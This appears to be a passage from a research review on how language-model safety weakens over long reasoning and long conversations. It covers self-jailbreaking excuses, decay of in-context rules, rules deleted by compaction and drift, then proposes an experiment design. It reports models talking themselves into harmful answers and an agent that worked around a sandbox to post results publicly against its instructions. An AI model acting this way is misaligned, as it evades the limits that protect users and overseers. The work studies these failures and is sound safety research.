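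The behaviour appeared after training on harmless mathematics and programming problems. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models made from them did so 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of those failures included at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. The researchers set the reasoning at 500 tokens, or about 375 words, so the failures did not require long reasoning.

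In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, so self-jailbreaking rarely came from a failure to recognise harm. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the three reasoning models tested classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses themselves had an effect by returning to 102 hand-checked cases. In each case, they kept everything before a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They measured how each version moved the model's internal state along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, on scales with no natural unit. The rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. Pushing the internal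 state back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made the model refuse more often, which links the internal change to behaviour.

Excuses could make longer reasoning less safe without anything running out, because each new sentence is another chance to write one. Later sentences can also bring a model back to refusing. Suppose that at every sentence, a model heading for refusal switches to compliance with probability a, and one heading for compliance switches back with probability b. If it starts out heading for refusal, the chance that it is still doing so after n sentences is

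q + (1 − q)(1 − a − b)ⁿ, where q = b / (a + b).

With a at 2% and b at 8%, this chance falls to 87% after ten sentences and settles at 80%. If the two probabilities are swapped, it falls to 48% and settles at 20%. If a model starts out heading for compliance, the chance rises to the same final level. Longer reasoning can therefore make one model safer and another less safe, even though neither becomes more likely to give in from one sentence to the next. Training determines a and b, which is consistent with the gains in models that were already robust.

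This simple model is incomplete. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, switches seem to be rare after the first sentence, at least for the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled. Constant probabilities also can't explain why the models that Jiang and colleagues tested became less safe with their usual reasoning, then safer again when forced to continue. The "Wait" added to extend their reasoning probably made them more likely to reconsider.

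Self-jailbreaking also helps to explain why models look safer without reasoning, since a model that writes no chain of thought cannot use one to justify complying with a harmful request. But removing the reasoning to improve safety would also remove its benefits for mathematics and programming.

Yong and Bach went back to the original version of one of the models and trained it on the same 1,000 reasoning problems, adding only about 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did about as well as before on mathematics and science.

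Yin and colleagues also repaired models with little data, using the 700 examples out of roughly 40,000 in which the refusal score fell furthest. This reduced harmful answers to one set of direct requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They did not compare these examples with 700 random ones. Yong and Bach succeeded with about 50 examples chosen at random from an existing safety collection, so the size of the fall may not be what made the 700 effective.

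After the extra training, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking excuses in the chain of thought, but the model had become less inclined to comply and refused anyway.

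## Safety rules over many turns: decay, reminders and deletion

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers show whether it has kept a rule, and this can affect what it does next. The software may also delete the rule.

### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used 4,416 trials to test how well 12 models kept rules as a conversation went on. Each model played an assistant debugging a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After a few specific requests, the user simply told the model to continue its investigation. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, which a program checked against the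 rules.

All eight rules were about formatting. Safety training gives a model no reason to avoid bullet points, so the study tested rules that exist only in the context, not trained refusals. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as these rules, but did not test one.

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage recorded results rule by rule for four models, and three broke bans significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

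Each percentage comes from 30 trials, which may be less independent than 30 separate conversations because the software always chose the most probable next token and trials without added material all followed the same script. The study's very small p-values are therefore hard to trust.

The difference between bans and requirements is also less consistent than the paper's title suggests. At turn 25, Mistral followed the bans on "however" and on first-person words in at least 97% of reports, but its compliance with the ban on code blocks had fallen to 53%. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every length.

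### More tokens or more turns

Some trials included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Across 4,004 trials, failures became more likely as the number of tokens grew, but the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own. Gamage concludes that dilution is the main cause.

A control for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B replaced the cloud tools with equally complex but neutral descriptions of monitoring probes. The cloud tools had raised the share of reports that broke a rule by about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. Their content accounted for 62% of the rise in Gemini and all of it in Llama, even though the neutral text was somewhat longer. Simple dilution does not predict this. Competition is not an obvious explanation either, because descriptions of cloud tools do not contradict a formatting rule. The cloud tools may have drawn the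 models further into the debugging task.

Mistral did not receive the neutral filler, but it was tested with and without the cloud tools, which added 10,000 tokens. From turn 10 onwards, it kept the bullet-point ban in an average of 37% of reports with the tools and 34% without them. The extra text had almost no effect on Mistral, although the number of turns clearly mattered. For Qwen 3.5, however, the tools cut the rate from 60% to 10% at turn 5. Pooling the results from all the models hides this difference.

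### Worn-out inhibition or missing examples

If the decline came from a general store of inhibition wearing out, all five bans should weaken together, but Mistral's compliance with three of them was still 87% or higher at turn 25. Inhibition is a possible explanation because a model keeping a ban has to suppress something it would otherwise write, much as the depletion group in the human replications had to leave some of the letters uncrossed. A requirement involves no such suppression, so following it would use little inhibition.

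Alternatively, the model may be copying its earlier responses. Every response that includes the incident number is an example for the next one, but a response without bullet points doesn't clearly illustrate a rule against them, because plenty of ordinary text has none.

Results from Nemotron 120B, an NVIDIA model, offer some support for copying. Without the added tools, the model included the incident number in only 37% of reports at turn 5 but in all of them at turn 25. This rise fits copying well, because a model must first have something to copy. Gamage treats such early lapses as evidence against copying, arguing that it should have kept compliance high from the start.

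Missing examples cannot fully explain the decay. The ban on bullet points decayed more than the other bans, even though it required numbered lists instead, which do leave examples in the conversation. The strict test may be part of the reason, since a single indented bullet inside a numbered list counted as a violation.

### Imitating a first violation

Copying could also explain why a ban fails more often as the turns go by. Once a model breaks a ban on bullet points, that response stays in the context as a clear example to copy. Suppose the chance of a first violation is 6% at every turn, and a model that breaks the rule once keeps breaking it. The chance it is still complying at turn t is then 0.94ᵗ. The table compares this with Mistral's record on bullet points.

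| Turn | 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.94ᵗ | 73% | 54% | 45% | 37% | 29% | 21% |

The match shows that compliance can fall steadily without any weakening, since in this calculation a model that has not yet slipped is no more likely to slip at turn 25 than at turn 1. It does not prove that Mistral copied itself, because the 6% comes from the same data and gradual dilution could produce a similar curve.

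A better test would give the model a long history with no violations. Gamage proposes this test but did not run it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had already done something similar with arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, they named one word and asked for the running total. To vary the number of mistakes in histories of the same length, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors.

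The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history of correct answers, so length alone hardly reduced their accuracy. They still did worse after a history with errors, imitating mistakes that the researchers had written into it.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought. They were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught these models to pursue the right answer rather than continue a pattern, or that dropping the reasoning from earlier turns reduced the influence of those turns. The task doesn't require restraint, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety rules.

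A model can fail problems it normally solves when its context contains earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without such mistakes. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.30 with two earlier mistakes and about zero with ten, when the model was no more likely to solve the problems it normally got right than the others. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was still 0.73 with two mistakes, so its normal accuracy still helped predict which problems it would solve.

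### Locking onto an unsafe stance

*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) reports a similar pattern with harmful requests. Some models adopted an unsafe stance early in a conversation and then repeated or defended it until the end. The researchers ran 450 conversations of 15 turns each, in which an attacking model instructed never to give up pressed one of three small reasoning models for dangerous information. Other models then judged the reasoning and the answer separately at every turn.

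With the plainest system prompt, 13% of answers from Phi-4-mini-reasoning were unsafe, compared with 32% from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 51% from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Under another prompt, Qwen gave a harmful answer after safe reasoning in 13.8% of its turns. In these turns, it often wrote in its chain of thought that it should refuse. After such a turn, it could keep repeating the harmful answer for the rest of the conversation.

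A store of restraint should be fullest in the first few turns, so the resource account doesn't predict early collapse. Self-imitation, in which a model copies its own earlier answers, fits better. However, the paper's main results count turns rather than conversations, so they don't show how often models kept giving unsafe answers once they had started. The attacker's constant pressure could also have kept answers unsafe without any copying. And some conversations did get worse gradually. When the system prompt described a paying user whom nobody was monitoring, Qwen usually began safely and became less safe in later turns.

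### Whether earlier refusals weaken later ones

If models imitate their earlier unsafe answers, they should also imitate their earlier refusals. Jordan's comparison of unrelated requests supported this prediction in five of nine models, but a harmless first question also lowered compliance, so the cause is unclear.

Another part of Jordan's study largely avoids that problem. It used requests from public test collections that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For the five of six models with at least 30 such requests, the reported differences imply that a harmless first question changed compliance by at most about 5 percentage points, while first refusing an unrelated request lowered it by roughly 5 to 28 points. Jordan ran each request only once per condition, so the figures for individual models are rough, but compliance fell after a refusal in all five.

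The effect of an unrelated refusal on Claude Opus 5 depended on the next request. Compliance rose by 16.8 points when that request was for a critical opinion, but fell by about 17 points on requests from the test collections. If safety adherence relied on a store that runs down with use, compliance would have moved in the same direction in both cases.

Jordan also tested asking a model for a milder version of what it had just refused. On critical opinions, this raised Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. One explanation Jordan offers is that a model keeps to the position it stated when it refused. A refusal to write instructions also covers a smaller set of instructions, but a model that has refused to rank every institution of some type and call the ranking objectively correct can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself.

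These tests used only one earlier refusal, which might not be enough to cause depletion. A stronger test would increase the number of refusals step by step. Jordan does cite work on the opposite case, in which hundreds of examples of harmful compliance made models more likely to comply.

### Drift that levels off

Models can also drift from their instructions without breaking a rule outright. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift as the difference between a test model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1:

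D = Σ q(y) · log[q(y) / p(y)],

where q(y) is the probability that the test model gives to token y and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. D is zero when the two agree completely. It measures distance from GPT-4.1, which is not the same as distance from safe behaviour.

In one task, models rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone over eight turns, while the user asked for increasingly incompatible changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing. Reminding the customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%. An automated judge's ratings of how well they kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

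Dongre and colleagues propose that a restoring force pulls a model back when it has drifted too far. Their evidence is a regression of each change in divergence on the level before it:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ + error.

The slope b would be negative even if nothing pulled the model back, so a negative slope does not show the restoring force they infer from it. After a six, the next roll of a die is usually lower, even though the rolls are independent.

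To calculate the size of this effect, let each Dₜ be a fixed average μ plus independent noise eₜ with variance σ². The change from one turn to the next is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, and its covariance with Dₜ is −σ². The variance of Dₜ is σ², so regressing the change on Dₜ gives a slope of −1. The change has variance 2σ², and the regression line explains half of it, for an R² of 0.5. The table compares the reported results with this benchmark. The plateau is the level at which the fitted line predicts no further change.

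| Model | Reminders | Slope | R² | Estimated plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | – | −1.00 | 0.50 | The average |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B are almost exactly what independent noise would give. A gradual pull towards the plateau would give a slope between −1 and 0, because part of each deviation would carry over to the next turn. None of the slopes is clearly in that range. Taken literally, a slope of −2.44 would mean that each deviation leads to an opposite one 1.44 times as large, so the swings would grow.

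The steep slopes probably arose by chance because the samples were small. The rank correlations in the paper are all values that seven data points can produce, so each line was apparently fitted to the seven changes between eight turns. With so few points, the slopes have standard errors of about 0.4 to 1.0, and none of the six is clearly different from −1.

The evidence that decay levels off is stronger than the evidence for a restoring force, although it covers only short conversations. Levelling off counts against a store that drains steadily and never refills. But it doesn't rule out a store that recovers between turns, because one that regains more as it empties would also level off.

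### What a reminder can show

A reminder adds text but gives the model no rest. If the model then follows the rule again, that is strong evidence that it had not used up a resource it needs to follow the rule.

Recovery after a reminder is weaker evidence against the conservation version of the strength model. The reminder might make the rule seem more important, and so have the same effect that payment had on depleted people. If it made the model draw on a reserve, adherence should eventually fall below the level in conversations without a reminder.

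Dongre and colleagues saw divergence rise again after some reminders, but dilution or new conflicting instructions could also cause this. Their averages cover whole conversations, so they can't show a late deficit. Reminders also did not help everywhere. The paper describes a consistent downward shift in the plateau, but the estimated plateau for Llama 3.1 70B went up.

Gamage recommends repeating bans at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral. These intervals come from the decay curves rather than from trials with reminders.

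### Rules that compaction deletes

A reminder is essential when the rule is no longer in the context. Chen (2026) studied what happens when compaction removes the rule in *Governance Decay*. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, did some harmless work and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Just before that request, the software replaced the earlier conversation with a short summary. Five rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The other four covered things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

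Across seven models, agents broke the rule in 0% of cases with the full conversation and 30% after compaction. With no rule, the figure was 47%. After compaction, the rate ranged from 0% in GLM-5.1 to 59% in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5.

Whether the summary kept the rule explains most of this. In a larger set of compacted conversations, some of which included text designed to get the rule removed, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it and never when the summary had kept it. Summaries that drop a rule may also be worse in other ways, so Chen tested the rule's effect directly in GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a full conversation of about 5,900 tokens, though that is too short to rule out dilution in much longer ones.

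Chen also had models work from each other's summaries on the five company policies. DeepSeek-V4 broke the policy in 93% of cases with its own summaries but 13% with GLM's. GLM broke it in 7% of cases with its own summaries but 53% with DeepSeek's. GLM broke policies less often mostly because it wrote better summaries.

When compaction deletes a rule, the model has no tokens from that rule to attend to. It follows the rule again as soon as the rule is restored, without a rest, so deletion is different from dilution and depletion. Compaction also shortens the context and removes most of the record of earlier work, which should have improved adherence if that record had been weakening it through dilution or functional depletion. Instead, adherence fell because the rule was no longer in the context.

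Training still protects some rules. After compaction, violations of the company policies rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of the rules that models tend to follow anyway rose by only 6, as the deletion explanation predicts.

In Chen's tests, which used tight word limits, shorter summaries kept the rule less often. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share that kept it from 88% to 23%. Compaction had no effect on rules in a system message that the software always preserved.

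The simplest remedy is to copy the rule back into the context after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. However, agents still broke the copied rule in 17% of cases when a recent message falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn it.

### What OpenAI has measured since 2025

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, but it gave no figures. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The company had chosen test conversations in which failure was especially likely, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher. Without a matching figure for short conversations, however, we can't tell how much reliability the models lost as conversations grew.

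OpenAI reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer than the earlier version when users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and that it stayed safer as conversations went on. The new version has new weights, so this suggests that training affects how well safeguards last.

The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 and the compaction in Chen's experiment both shorten a conversation, but unlike the compaction, the summaries keep the parts that matter for safety. OpenAI reported that updates including these summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm in tests across several conversations. The updates also included training to use the summaries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the summaries alone.

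Agents that work unattended for hours or days have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, without giving numbers, that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

One incident in the report looks more like a conflict between instructions than forgetting. OpenAI had told an agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for its benchmark said to post them publicly on GitHub. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, so this agent's greater persistence led it to break OpenAI's instruction.

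## Designing an experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Two of the closest experiments on language models each lack a key comparison. Gamage gave neutral filler to two models, but not to those whose compliance with bans fell most, because they joined the study after the design of that control was final. Jordan compared refusing a request unrelated to the final one with answering a harmless question on the same subject as the final one, so the change of subject could explain part of the difference. Jordan names an unrelated harmless question as the missing condition. Ego-depletion research had similar gaps for about two decades, and its errors are a good guide to what an experiment on models needs.

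### Tasks that may not require restraint

Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, argue that more replications could not settle the dispute over ego depletion while nobody knew which tasks required self-control. Researchers often chose a task because an earlier study had found depletion with it, which is circular. Others chose a task because it took effort or was hard, so even balancing on one leg came to count as self-control. Multiplying three-digit numbers was the depleting task in one study and the undemanding control task in another. The theory also depends on both tasks in an experiment drawing on the same resource, and the only evidence that they did was the depletion effect. When an experiment found no depletion, a defender could always reply that it had used the wrong tasks.

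A refusal by a language model may not involve restraint either. If a model declines a request in every sample, it may have no tendency to comply that it needs to overcome. Researchers need a definition of restraint that does not depend on the effect they hope to find. For example, they could count a refusal as restraint when a version of the model without safety training fulfils the request and the trained version refuses it in most samples but not all. To test whether different kinds of refusal rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, they could extract a refusal direction from requests about fraud, weaken it, and see whether the model also refuses fewer requests about weapons.

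The conditions being compared also need to test the same thing. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how models respond to follow-up questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. One prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so an invented answer was no longer a mistake. The comparison using this prompt showed a difference of 15 percentage points, but Crayton set it aside because the two prompts tested different things. Competing text that presents a harmful request as fiction would cause a similar problem by changing what counts as a safe reply.

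### Treatments that nobody checked

Lurquin and Miyake point out that some depleting tasks, such as watching a video while ignoring words on the screen, gave no measure of how well people did them. Experimenters therefore could not tell whether participants had exercised any self-control. Vohs and colleagues checked by comparing reported effort between their two groups. The difference ranged from 0.08 to 4.57 standard deviations across laboratories, partly because they used different tasks. Without that check, a laboratory at the low end could have mistaken a failed treatment for evidence against the theory.

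Similarly, 50,000 tokens of added text may leave a model's attention to a rule almost unchanged, in which case a stable refusal rate would not be evidence for or against dilution. Checking whether a manipulation worked is easier with a model than with a person. Asking people between the two tasks how tired they are might affect how they do the second one. With a model, researchers can copy the context, ask the model to state the rule in the copy, and then discard the copy, so the question never enters the original context.

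### Flexible analysis, small samples and missing results

In *Self-reports from behind the scenes*, Wolff, Baumann and Englert (2018) surveyed 277 researchers who had published on ego depletion. Of these, 37.7% admitted to having used questionable research practices, most commonly reporting only some outcomes. On average, respondents had published 3.4 papers on the subject and completed another 2.68 studies that went unpublished. The survey went to 1,721 people, so those who finished it may not represent the field.

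Experiments on language models leave researchers at least as much room for choice. Fu and colleagues used a lenient rule for what counts as safe, while Lu and colleagues used a strict one. Both rules are defensible, but a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could make a decline look small or large.

Exclusions carry the same risk when they mainly affect one group, as the rule about forbidden letters did in the 2021 replication. Excluding unreadable answers could have the same effect in a model experiment, since some models produce more of them when the input is long. It is safer to keep every trial and report unreadable answers as a separate outcome.

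Samples were small partly because published effects were inflated. Nearly two thirds of the researchers who told Wolff and colleagues how they chose their sample size had based it on published studies. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.62 (80% statistical power) requires just over 40 people per group. If the true effect is 0.06, the 2021 estimate, the same power requires about 4,360.

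Safety benchmarks are also often too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight and found that none had 80% power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, which requires about 3,680 requests per model. A fall in refusal from 80% to 75% is easier to detect, but the widely used AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, would still have only about a 49% chance of detecting it with one answer per request in each condition. AgentHarm's 44 public tasks would have about a 9% chance.

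Null results may be even more likely to go unreported in this field, because a run can take an afternoon and nobody else has to know about it. Published results can also be hard to interpret. Kaur examined nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### A theory that changed after each failure

Lurquin and Miyake object that the conservation version of the strength model can fit any data, because nobody has specified when people conserve the resource and when they use it.

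Defenders also added conditions after the 2016 replication failed. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* recounts that Baumeister and Vohs replied that a depleting task must first build a habit that people then have to resist, and that pencil and paper work better than a computer. The letter task in the 2021 replication met both conditions, but the effect was still small.

Defenders of a resource account of refusal could explain away failed predictions in the same way. If 50 refusals do not weaken the next one, they could say the resource may last for 500. If the model refuses more often, they could say the decline may not have started yet. They should state in advance how many refusals will produce how large a decline, and how long a break must be to reverse it.

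### When the judge misses harm

Grading is a further source of error in experiments on models. Another model usually classifies each answer as harmful or not, and it may miss harm in long text, as the guardrails did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Let p be the true share of harmful answers in one condition, β the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and α the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

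(1 − β)p + α(1 − p),

which differs from the truth by α(1 − p) − βp. If this error is the same in two conditions, it cancels out when researchers compare them. If not, the discrepancy goes straight into the measured difference.

Suppose the true share of harmful answers rises from 20% in a short condition to 25% in a long one. The judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both conditions, but catches 95% of the harmful answers in the short condition and only 70% in the long one. The measured shares are therefore 20.6% and 19.0%, so a 5-point rise in harmful answers appears as a 1.6-point fall.

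A good overall score for the judge does not rule this out. Crayton's automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), yet its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. In one comparison, the scorer's ratings gave a difference of 9.3 points, while a separate language model's ratings of the same answers gave 2.3, which is compatible with no difference. Crayton had no human labels, so the second model could be wrong too. With only 48 answers per prompt, the variation in false alarms could also be chance.

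*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length on an LLM judge's accuracy depended on the collection of texts, and some judges were more accurate on longer texts. Experimenters therefore have to test their own judge on their own material. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes one such test, which gives the judge a terse refusal and a padded, content-free refusal for each harmful request. A similar test for harmful answers would put the same harmful passage into a short answer and a long one.

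The judge should read only the test request and the answer, as Jordan's judges did, so that a long history can't lengthen the judge's task or reveal which condition the answer came from. A search for set phrases should not replace the judge, because it can miss unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), such a search labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe, while two judges from different companies each flagged about 8% of a sample of 250. The judges agreed on 95.2% of that sample, though two judges who each flagged 8% at random would agree on about 85%.

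If people label some of the answers, researchers can correct the judge's figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. In the example above, the formula recovers the true 20% and 25% only if it uses a separate sensitivity for each condition. Estimating these sensitivities takes many labelled answers. With 48 per condition, one of Crayton's corrected differences was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. For the main comparisons, it would be better to have people label both conditions' answers to the same requests and calculate the difference directly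 from those labels.

### The histories and the test request

In the proposed experiment, a system prompt states a safety rule, a history follows, and the context ends with a test request. The harmful version of the request asks for something the rule forbids, while the harmless version has similar wording and the same subject but breaks no rule. The history contains one of four kinds of material.

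| History | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests on other subjects, each followed by a refusal |
| Equally hard neutral work | The same requests as items to sort by subject, each followed by a correct answer |
| Neutral filler | Ordinary prose, divided into the same number of exchanges |
| Competing text | The same prose, with five passages that contradict the rule |

The sorting task exposes the model to the same harmful material without giving it anything to refuse. In a pilot study, experimenters would adjust the number of categories until the model made about as many mistakes sorting requests as judging whether they were harmful. The replies in all four histories should be the same length, measured in the model's own tokens. Gamage's neutral tool descriptions averaged 620 tokens, versus 482 for the cloud tools they replaced.

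The experiment should use the model's own refusals, collected in advance from fresh contexts. If the model had to refuse during the experiment, it would sometimes comply instead. In Jordan's study, models declined the large opening request in 82.3% to 100% of trials. Dropping the trials in which the model complied would not solve this, because the remaining requests might no longer match those in the comparison condition.

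The filler has to be visible, ordinary text, because masking and blank space themselves reduce performance. Every length includes five contradictory passages, whereas in Liu's competing texts the number grew with length.

### Assigned length and the extra arms

Each history comes in versions of 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Four histories, three lengths and two test requests make 24 conditions, and two further conditions have no history. The experimenters set the length, so a difficult request cannot cause a long history.

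At 64,000 tokens, three extra arms follow each of the four histories:

- A reminder repeats the rule just before the test request. In all other conditions, an unrelated sentence of the same length takes its place.
- A break replaces the last 1,000 tokens of the history with light conversation that says nothing about rules or harm. The total length stays the same.
- A deletion arm removes the rule from the system prompt and keeps the history.

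Running the break after every history is important because if light conversation raised refusals as much after a novel as after 400 refusals, the increase would not show that the model had recovered from refusing.

Another arm has the model go through the refusals, then deletes them from the context before the test request. In an open model that researchers run themselves, the context is then identical to that of the arm without a history, so the two refusal rates should differ only by chance. A larger difference would point to a fault in the software. In a commercial product, the provider may carry information over from earlier turns, so this arm tests whether deleting the visible history removes all of it.

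The last two conditions keep the length at 64,000 tokens and vary the share of refusals in the history. Refusals make up 25% of the history in one condition and 50% in the other, and the rest is filler. Lurquin and Miyake recommend varying the demands of the first task in steps like these, which they say ego-depletion researchers rarely did. Functional depletion predicts that the model will refuse the test request less often as the share of earlier refusals rises, while simple dilution predicts no change.

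Reasoning length needs a separate run, because a conversation history differs from a chain of thought. Researchers would randomly assign how much the model reasons before its final answer, on both harmful requests and equally hard harmless ones. They would also give some chains the same first sentence. If early reasoning determines the answer, fixing that sentence should remove most of the effect of anything before it.

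### Attention and refusal score as checks

With an open model, researchers can measure how much attention goes to the rule and to the test request when the answer begins. They should choose the attention heads in a short context, as Liu did, before looking at long ones. Otherwise they could search thousands of heads until they found a few that fit the result.

The share of attention almost always falls when text grows, so a second measure is useful. Chen and colleagues compared attention per token:

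density ratio = (attention to the passage / its tokens) / (attention to the filler / its tokens).

The ratio is 1 at every length for a head that spreads its attention evenly. If neutral filler lowers the rule's share of attention but the ratio stays high, the head still picks out the rule, and the loss is only dilution. If the ratio also falls, the head has become worse at distinguishing the rule from the text around it.

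The refusal score is the other check, provided that the probe has learned from both refused and answered harmful requests at all three lengths.

Neither measurement shows what caused a decline. Researchers could therefore increase attention to the rule in the long filler condition and see whether refusals return. As a control, they could make the same change in randomly chosen attention heads. Researchers usually cannot do this with commercial models, so experiments on those models would provide evidence only about behaviour.

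### What would count as support

The table uses a provisional threshold of 5 percentage points for differences in refusal rates. Anyone running the experiment could choose another, as long as they chose it beforehand.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Functional depletion | The model refuses the harmful request at least 5 points less often after refusals than after sorting. The gap grows with the number of refusals, and a break narrows it. |
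| Dilution | Refusal falls by at least 5 points between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of filler. The rule's share of attention falls too, and raising it restores refusal. |
| Competition | Refusal is at least 5 points lower with contradictory passages than with filler of the same length, even at 2,000 tokens. |
| Deletion | Refusal falls by at least 5 points when the rule is missing, and a reminder restores it. |
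| Early decision | The effect of the history mostly disappears when the reasoning starts with the same sentence. |
| General loss of ability | The model also does worse on the harmless requests and on recalling the rule. |

More than one row can be true. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to read partial results. If earlier refusals weakened later ones but a break did not help, the cause could be the content of the refusals, so the result would not be enough to show depletion.

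The harmless requests also help to distinguish confusion from a change in the model's threshold for refusing. Confusion would make the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests converge, while a changed threshold would move both in the same direction.

The experiment would test the conservation version of the resource account by adding a second harmful request a few thousand tokens after some of the reminders. A lower refusal rate for that request than in conversations without a reminder would support the conservation version.

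### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose that the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in one condition, and researchers want 80% power to detect a fall to 75%. If all answers are independent, the number they need in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a single answer in the two conditions. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

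Ten answers to the same request are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if answers to one request are no more alike than answers to different requests, and 1 if they are identical. With m answers per request, the required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each request gets ten answers and the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The experiment then needs about 6,000 answers per condition, from 600 requests.

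| Answers per request | Requests per condition | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 727 | 2,180 |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 550 | 55,000 |

Researchers need about 545 different requests, however many answers they collect. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, 120 prompts produced 2,400 answers with an intraclass correlation of 0.258, which gave only as much statistical information as 407 independent answers. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 13 runs per task and had design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so its statistical power depended mainly on the number of tasks, which was 36.

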